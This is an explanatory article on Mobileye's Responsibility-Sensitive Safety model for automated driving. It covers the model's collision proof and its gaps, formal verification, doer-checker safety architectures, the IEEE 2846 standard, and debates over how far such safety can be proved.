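A car that keeps to the limit may still hit someone, but slowly. If it passes at 2 m and a child runs out at 10 km/h, she reaches its path after 0.7 s, when the car is still moving at 1.3 m/s. Mobileye expects its rule to ensure either that both are moving very slowly when they collide, so the harm should not be severe, or that the car is much slower than the pedestrian, in which case Mobileye considers it common sense to blame the pedestrian. But the rule for assigning responsibility guarantees neither outcome. Suppose a teenager sprints out at 5 m/s from 1 m away, into the path of a car doing 4.9 m/s, when the speed limit for that distance would have been 1.9 m/s.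 They collide after 0.2 s, before the car has to brake. The car has travelled 98 cm, slightly less than the teenager, so it is not responsible for the collision under the rule, even though it was moving at 18 km/h.

Calling the child responsible is also odd. Few people would blame a six-year-old who was chasing a ball, and a driver who knew that children played there would get little sympathy just because the car's average speed was lower than the child's.

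In the revised paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead assume limits on how fast hidden road users move, which depend on the place and on who has priority. For example, a driver emerging from behind a building may assume that hidden traffic is not travelling unreasonably fast. Beside parked cars, the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run out. This is weaker than Mobileye's plain-language rule, which requires drivers near a school to expect a hidden pedestrian to run out. The model could include this stricter duty, but only if someone sets a high enough assumed speed for hidden children near schools.

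### Why cars that follow the rules don't collide

Under RSS, a car is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response beforehand, so a car that always responds properly is, by definition, never responsible. The paper's central result is that if all cars on a road always make the proper response, no two of them will collide.

The proof is by induction and considers two cars at a time. It starts when one of them first pulls away, a moment that must be safe because the rules forbid pulling away in a dangerous situation. Suppose the cars have reached some safe moment without colliding. They can't collide before the situation becomes dangerous, because a crash requires both gaps to be unsafe. When it does become dangerous, both cars respond properly, and the safe distances leave them enough room to stop closing in before they touch. Either the situation then becomes safe again,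 or the cars stay apart without approaching each other. Each time it becomes safe again, the same argument applies from that moment.

Checking cars in pairs is enough only if a car's duties to different neighbours never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules to avoid such conflicts. Each duty limits how much the car may accelerate or how it may move sideways, so a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. If it must brake at no less than 3 m/s² for the car ahead and no less than 4 m/s² for another, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. If neighbours are closing in on both sides, it must not move towards either, so it drives straight on. The computer can also consider each neighbour separately, without working through every combination of what they might do.

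The proof treats braking and steering as independent, though both rely on the same limited tyre grip. On a slippery road, a car that must brake both lengthwise and sideways at a junction may be unable to do both, even though no two duties formally conflict.

The paper also proves that no crashes happen if all road users follow the rules, even when vehicles hide each other from view, a result it calls "utopia". Two road users 10 cm apart must be able to see each other. If two that are further apart can't, something between them is blocking the view, and it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The proof extends this reasoning from short distances to longer ones and concludes that everyone behaves as if they could see everyone else. But it assumes that the obstacle is another road user who follows the rules, so it doesn't cover buildings, the paper's first example of a blocked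 view. The result may well hold for buildings too, since both drivers must allow for hidden traffic moving at any reasonable speed.

When a driver breaks the rules, there may be a crash for which nobody in the collision is responsible. For example, a car is following another at a safe distance. The leading car gets far too close to a stationary vehicle and swerves at the last moment, and the following car hits the stationary vehicle. The following driver was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance. The leader broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, and according to the paper, it is unclear whether anyone can blame him for it.

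"Utopia" also depends on everyone being able to comply. In the icy valley described earlier, no driver can brake at the required rate. Hasuo compares the rules to a contract, in which each driver's safety depends on the others complying, and calls a world without crashes unrealistic while people are driving. He also distinguishes the collision proof, which is a theorem, from the claim that a car obeys Mobileye's five common-sense rules. That claim can't be a theorem, because the rules have no exact mathematical meaning.

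### Checks by computer and on paper

Proofs written by people can contain mistakes, so Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the lengthwise part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems combining computer decisions with continuous motion. In their model, cars may accelerate or brake freely while the gap is safe and must make the proper response when it isn't. They proved that no sequence of such choices leads to a collision. For cars going the same way, the proof relies on the fact that, at every moment, if both cars braked at their assumed rates, the rear car would stop behind the front one.

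They then narrowed the general model to specific controllers and translated these into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Their method also produces monitors, which compare a car's actual motion with the model and detect when the proof no longer applies.

The computer proof makes an error in the algebra very unlikely, but it relies on Mobileye's assumptions. It requires the rear car's guaranteed braking to be weaker than the front car's hardest braking, so it doesn't cover the crash midway through braking that Koopman and colleagues found. It also assumes that a car stops and changes gear before it goes backwards, which isn't true of a car sliding back down an icy hill.

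Mobileye separately tried to settle whether the model's verdicts match human judgement, using a list of 37 crash scenarios from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The list covers 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in 2004 data. Mobileye left out the scenarios that involve only one road user, such as mechanical failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects. For the others, it used diagrams to work out who would be responsible. Under the model, the driver behind is responsible in the four scenarios where the car in front speeds up, drives slowly, brakes or stops.

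The exercise shows that the definitions produce an answer in many common situations. It is weak evidence that people would agree with those answers, because Mobileye supplied the human judgement itself instead of asking drivers, courts or insurers. The exercise also involved no cars, so the 99.4% doesn't measure how many crashes RSS would prevent.

### A dispute about provable safety

RSS has also become an example in a wider argument about whether anyone can prove an AI system safe. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk, uses RSS to argue against critics who doubt that proofs are useful in the physical world. Its author, David, proposes combining verified basic software, engineering estimates of sensor failures, and RSS driving rules. Simple, verified code would check the planned actions of the car's neural network.

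The post originally claimed that if everyone else obeyed the law, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Oliver, a commenter, said this was obviously false, because the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, or the car might misread its layout even with perfect sensors. David changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents, added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and events such as lightning strikes, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title.

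Oliver's deeper objection is that people want a proof that certain outcomes can't happen, and RSS provides one only for a very simplified world. Nobody, he argues, cares about responsibility for its own sake. He thinks extending such a proof to real roads is the main difficulty for provably safe AI, so an example that skips this step shows little. He adds that a car could satisfy the model and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if the model's assumptions about them were wrong.

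David replies that demanding no harm at all is too much, because only a system powerful enough to control everyone else could meet that demand. Where many people and machines act together, safety comes from guarantees about how each of them behaves. We already call a person a safe driver even though someone else might crash into her. He compares this to software, where proving that a program is free of certain bugs is worthwhile even though it doesn't stop a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

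Oliver was right about the original sentence, and the rules for hidden pedestrians support his wider point. A car can keep to every limit and still hit a child if the limits assume that children don't run into the road. David's narrower claim is more defensible. RSS does give a guarantee about a physical system, and that guarantee is useful where the assumed limits are realistic, as on a dry highway, but it is a poor model for cases where the victim can't be expected to follow any rules.

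Another commenter doubted that the model could rely so heavily on the notion of "cause". If a car skids on oil from an overturned truck, the truck driver may be at fault, but if it skids on ice, a city might be to blame for not salting the road. The same commenter noted that Mobileye hoped a recognised safety model would protect carmakers from unwarranted liability, which gives the company a reason to make its definitions look more complete than they are.

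Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require the car to have exactly the right level of uncertainty about things it has never encountered. The movements of toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of scooter are hard to predict. Dietterich suggested using the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Koopman and colleagues' separate limits for different roads and weather are one attempt to shrink them for RSS.

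## What carmakers, IEEE 2846 and regulators took from the model

A carmaker can use RSS without rebuilding its planning software around it. One program, often based on machine learning, plans the driving, and a much simpler program checks each plan against the RSS safe distances. Intel and Mobileye promoted this use to carmakers and hoped that the same rules would become an industry standard and a test for regulators. The standard that followed, IEEE 2846, kept the assumed limits on how other road users behave but left out the car's own duties.

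### A simple checker beside a complex planner

Intel calls this arrangement "doer-checker". In Weast's *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, an AI planner proposes an action, and a checker either passes it on or substitutes the proper response.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a design is safe. In its version, an advanced controller drives the car, and a baseline controller carries out only the proper response. A decision module switches to the baseline controller just before the gap becomes too short, and switches back once the gap is comfortably safe. In the earlier example, two cars at 25 m/s needed 50.4 m between them. If the advanced controller tries to close the gap to 40 m, the baseline controller takes over and starts braking at 4 m/s² while the gap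 is still slightly above 50 m.

The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works. It needs a baseline controller that avoids a collision from any safe starting point, and a switch that acts in time. This suits planners built on machine learning, which are too complicated to prove safe directly. Engineers can also retrain the planner without redoing the proof, which partly addresses Mobileye's complaint that a one-line change to the planning code makes the mileage record worthless.

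Eberhart and colleagues also stack two checkers for a car that has to pull over. The first guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place without a collision, provided nearby vehicles hold a constant speed. If one changes speed, the second checker applies the ordinary RSS rule, which still prevents a collision but may keep the car from reaching its stopping place.

Neither checker protects against bad sensing. If the car's picture of the road leaves out a pedestrian, the checker will approve a plan that drives into her. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) accepts that RSS needs accurate positions and speeds. Weast argues that many sensing errors are harmless, since missing an object 50 m from the road wouldn't change the proper response. He adds that an extra margin can allow for small errors. He is less convincing when he says false alarms cause no crash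 as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Mobileye's 2017 paper counted false alarms as dangerous because some drivers follow too closely.

The checker will also act too late if ice prevents the braking it assumes.

### The open library and Mobileye's own cars

Intel released an open-source C++ library that carmakers can place between their planning software and the car's controls. The carmaker's code supplies the positions and speeds of nearby road users. The library checks the distance to each one, combines the proper responses and converts them into limits on the car's motion. The carmaker's code then applies those limits to the planner's commands.

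Weast's slides describe the library as covering only the RSS rules for cars in the same lane, oncoming cars, neighbouring lanes and intersections. A carmaker using that version would have to write the most disputed rules itself, those for pedestrians and hidden road users.

In late 2019, Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* listed the Chinese internet company Baidu and the French parts supplier Valeo among the adopters of RSS. Baidu had built an open-source version of RSS into its Apollo driving platform. The list doesn't show how much either company's cars relied on RSS in traffic.

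Mobileye still uses RSS. Its *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) lists the model as one of two safety frameworks behind Mobileye Drive, its self-driving system for robotaxis, shuttles, buses and delivery vehicles. The other, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, includes an independent "Guardian" layer that monitors every driving decision.

In June 2026 Mobileye (2026) also announced plans to launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, with about 100 vehicles. If the first fleet succeeds, the company wants about 17,000 vehicles over the following five years. The announcement refers to "robust safety frameworks" without naming RSS, but the service will use Mobileye Drive, and so presumably RSS. Popa (2026) points out in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the plan puts Mobileye in competition with some of its customers.

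The first fleet will produce crash statistics slowly. If each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year, 100 vehicles will cover 5 million miles a year, less than the 7.1 million miles used in the early comparison of Waymo with human drivers.

### Planning on a server outside the car

A car can save energy and computing power by sending some of its work to a server, but the commands then arrive later. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz of Ulm University adapted RSS to this delay in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. They made an object appear in front of a simulated car and timed its reaction over 500 runs. In 99% of cases, the car reacted within 0.319 s when it planned its own path and within 0.450 s when a server did the planning. If the other values are the same as in the earlier example, the safe gap at 25 m/s is 51.2 m when the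 car plans its own path and 56.2 m when the server does.

The researchers add a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. In this state the gap is too short for planning on the server but still long enough for the car to take over. Taking over adds 0.054 s if the car's own planner is already running slowly in the background, and 0.096 s if it is not. In the example, the guarded state begins at 56.2 m, and the car starts warming up its own planner. At 53.3 m it takes over from the server and brakes.

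On eight drives in Ulm, researchers used a second car to create dangerous situations. The guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and gave the test car time to prepare for a necessary one six times. Four times, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous. These drives tested the switching more than the distances, because the researchers had added 0.3 s to the response times to make critical situations easier to create.

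In simulation, the new method used the server less than an earlier one that chose by location alone, but the car was in danger for a smaller share of the time it used the server. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers measured danger with the same RSS rules that the method uses to switch. The response times they used are also too short to prove safety, because they are 99th-percentile values, which a car that plans ten times a second will exceed about once every ten seconds. The researchers consider this acceptable because the next planning cycle follows 0.1 s later.

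### How the standard moved away from RSS

In late 2019 the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, approved a project on how automated vehicles make decisions. Jack Weast led the working group while he was Mobileye's vice president for automated vehicle standards. According to Tom's Hardware, RSS was to be the starting point for a rule-based mathematical model and a method for testing whether a car conformed to it. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) gives the project's original title as "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision-Making".

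The group soon narrowed its aim. By mid-2020, it planned a minimum set of assumptions, ways to verify their use, and one example model (IEEE, 2020). The final scope replaced the model with examples of how developers could use the assumptions.

Other companies had a large part in this work. Qi Hommes of Waymo became vice chair and Kevin Gay of Uber became secretary. The self-driving companies Aurora and Nuro, the carmaker Rivian and the American standards agency NIST had joined by the end of 2020 (IEEE, 2021). The group reviewed RSS alongside rival models, including Rulebooks, which ranks driving rules by priority, and Nvidia's Safety Force Field.

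Nvidia's model offers a guarantee very similar to Mobileye's. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, by Nistér, Lee and colleagues, says that no car can guarantee safety whatever others do, but each can guarantee not to contribute to an unsafe situation. It adds that there would be no collisions if everyone did the same. In 2019, Shashua accused Nvidia of copying RSS. The IEEE 2846 working group may have settled on assumptions that both models could use partly because prescribing either model would have meant taking a side in this dispute.

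IEEE (2022) approved the standard on 24 March 2022 and published it on 22 April. Weast had stepped down as chair by June, and IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022) names Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair. By January 2023, IEEE (2023) listed Gay as chair, with Favaro and Chris Becker of Zoox as the other officers.

### What IEEE 2846 requires

The standard tells developers which behaviour by other road users their safety models must take into account. It calls behaviour "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. In slides on the nearly finished draft, IEEE (2022) set out seven common scenarios and the limits that apply in each. These are some of them:

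| Scenario for the ego vehicle | Limits to assume for the other road user |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside another road user | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Driving with someone behind | Greatest acceleration, weakest braking, response time |
| Meeting a pedestrian who is crossing | Speed, rate of turning, response time |
| Approaching an intersection with a blocked view | Acceleration, braking and rate of turning of anyone who may be hidden |

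The first and third rows contain the same four quantities as the RSS following-distance formula: bmax for the car in front, and a, bmin and ρ for the car behind. RSS requires whichever car is behind, including the automated one, to keep to the last three. IEEE 2846 uses them only as assumptions about other road users, and doesn't require the ego vehicle to keep a particular distance or respond in a particular way.

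RSS is more visible in the part of IEEE 2846 that gives guidance without adding requirements. That part lists features shared by the reviewed models, such as defining a hazardous situation, defining "proper responses" and distinguishing the road user who creates a danger from the one who responds to it.

Leaving out the ego vehicle's duties also removes the guarantee that RSS offers when every car obeys it. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point out that the standard has no procedure for assessing conformity and doesn't ensure that two conforming vehicles are safe together. For example, one company might assume cars ahead never brake harder than 6 m/s², while another builds a car that brakes at 8 m/s². With the earlier example's other values, the first company's car would follow at 37.4 m. If the second company's car braked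 at 8 m/s² in front of it, the first would have to brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop in time, instead of the planned 4, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

According to the January 2022 slides, only IEEE 2846 "provides a framework for acceptable risk". That claim is too strong for a document without numbers or pass marks. IEEE itself says that the standard excludes errors in sensing and prediction, and that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios.

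### Choosing the numbers

The draft gives each limit as a symbol, so developers have to find the values themselves. This is difficult even for braking. Weast's slides list maximum braking of 8.2 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic and 12.6 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. In the earlier example, the required gap is 51 m if the car ahead can brake like the Civic and 65 m if it can brake like the Porsche.

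The range is wider still for pedestrians. The working group reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. One gives a top walking speed of 1.8 m/s, and another gives a top speed of 4.6 m/s for people crossing illegally at an intersection. The highest figure for a running pedestrian is 12.4 m/s, about Usain Bolt's peak speed.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits for four of the IEEE 2846 scenarios from recorded traffic. Its method fits the standard's definition because it uses behaviour that occurs at a measurable rate. But limits based on ordinary behaviour, like RSS values fitted to recorded driving, can understate what people do in an emergency.

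A companion paper from IEEE (2023) shows how three formal safety models use the assumptions. IEEE then published a longer guide, recommended practice 3321-2024, from a task force led by Scott Schnelle of Waymo. It helps developers decide which scenarios and road users matter, and update their assumptions as a situation changes. IEEE (2024) also describes how developers check their chosen values by analysing how the safety model behaves with them. Such an analysis would reveal, for instance, a value of bmax that causes constant unnecessary braking. The working group warns that complying with the guide "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

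The 2025 amendment, 2846a, adds lane changes and more types of road user. Its planned scope also included merging lanes and guidance on building complex scenarios from simple ones. Like the original, it was not meant to prescribe how the automated vehicle should behave.

### Adoption, citation and resemblance among regulators

In his slides, Weast offered RSS to regulators as an objective benchmark for automated vehicle safety. The clearest sign of official adoption came from China, where the transport ministry planned to use RSS as the framework for a coming safety standard, according to a 2019 Tom's Hardware report. This plan is weaker evidence of adoption than a rule in force would be.

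There is evidence that US agencies had contact with the IEEE group, but not that they adopted RSS. NHTSA speakers presented to the group in 2020, and NIST joined as a member. Mobileye's exercise with NHTSA's crash scenarios was the company's own work, so it doesn't show that the agency endorsed RSS.

European rules contain numbers that look like RSS parameters. The January 2022 slides present two such rules as precedents for IEEE 2846. One is a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², the same kind of limit as bmax. The other is UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN figure concerns the automated car's own braking and sets no limit for other vehicles. The similarity doesn't show that either regulator borrowed from Mobileye, since any rule about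 following distance has to deal with braking.

Regulation 157 also tests whether a car can cope with a scripted set of cut-ins. Li and colleagues use it as an example of checking every company's car against a common reference, and show why this may not be enough. In a simple analogy, two points are "safe" together if they are no more than one metre apart. Two points on opposite sides of a reference point, each a metre from it, both pass the test, but they are two metres apart and therefore unsafe together. Adding reference points excludes more candidates, but it increases the number that are certain to be safe with every other candidate that passes.

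In research on safety standards, RSS now appears as one option among several. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) suggests RSS thresholds as one way to fill in the safety measures of SAE J3237, a standard on metrics for automated driving. IEEE 2846 deals with the assumptions an automated vehicle makes about other road users. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead specifies what those road users may reasonably expect from the vehicle, which a pedestrian needs to know when deciding whether to cross.

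### A supplier writing its own test

The obvious objection to Intel's role is that its subsidiary Mobileye sold self-driving systems, had published the model the group started from, and employed the group's chair. If RSS had become the test, Mobileye would have had a head start in passing it, and rivals would have had to defend the safety of their cars in Mobileye's terms.

Intel replied that RSS is open and technology-neutral. Anyone can read the formulas, use the library or apply the rules to a car with different sensors. Tom's Hardware suggested that making RSS a standard might take the politics out of it. Intel is right about access and hardware, but that doesn't settle who should decide what counts as careful driving. The rule that a car wasn't responsible for hitting a faster-moving child was just as open, and a company that builds the cars had an interest in how it was written.

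IEEE 2846 largely avoids favouring Mobileye, because engineers from several competing companies helped to write it and it doesn't prescribe RSS or any other test. A regulator who wants a test still has to choose the parameter values and decide what the car must do.
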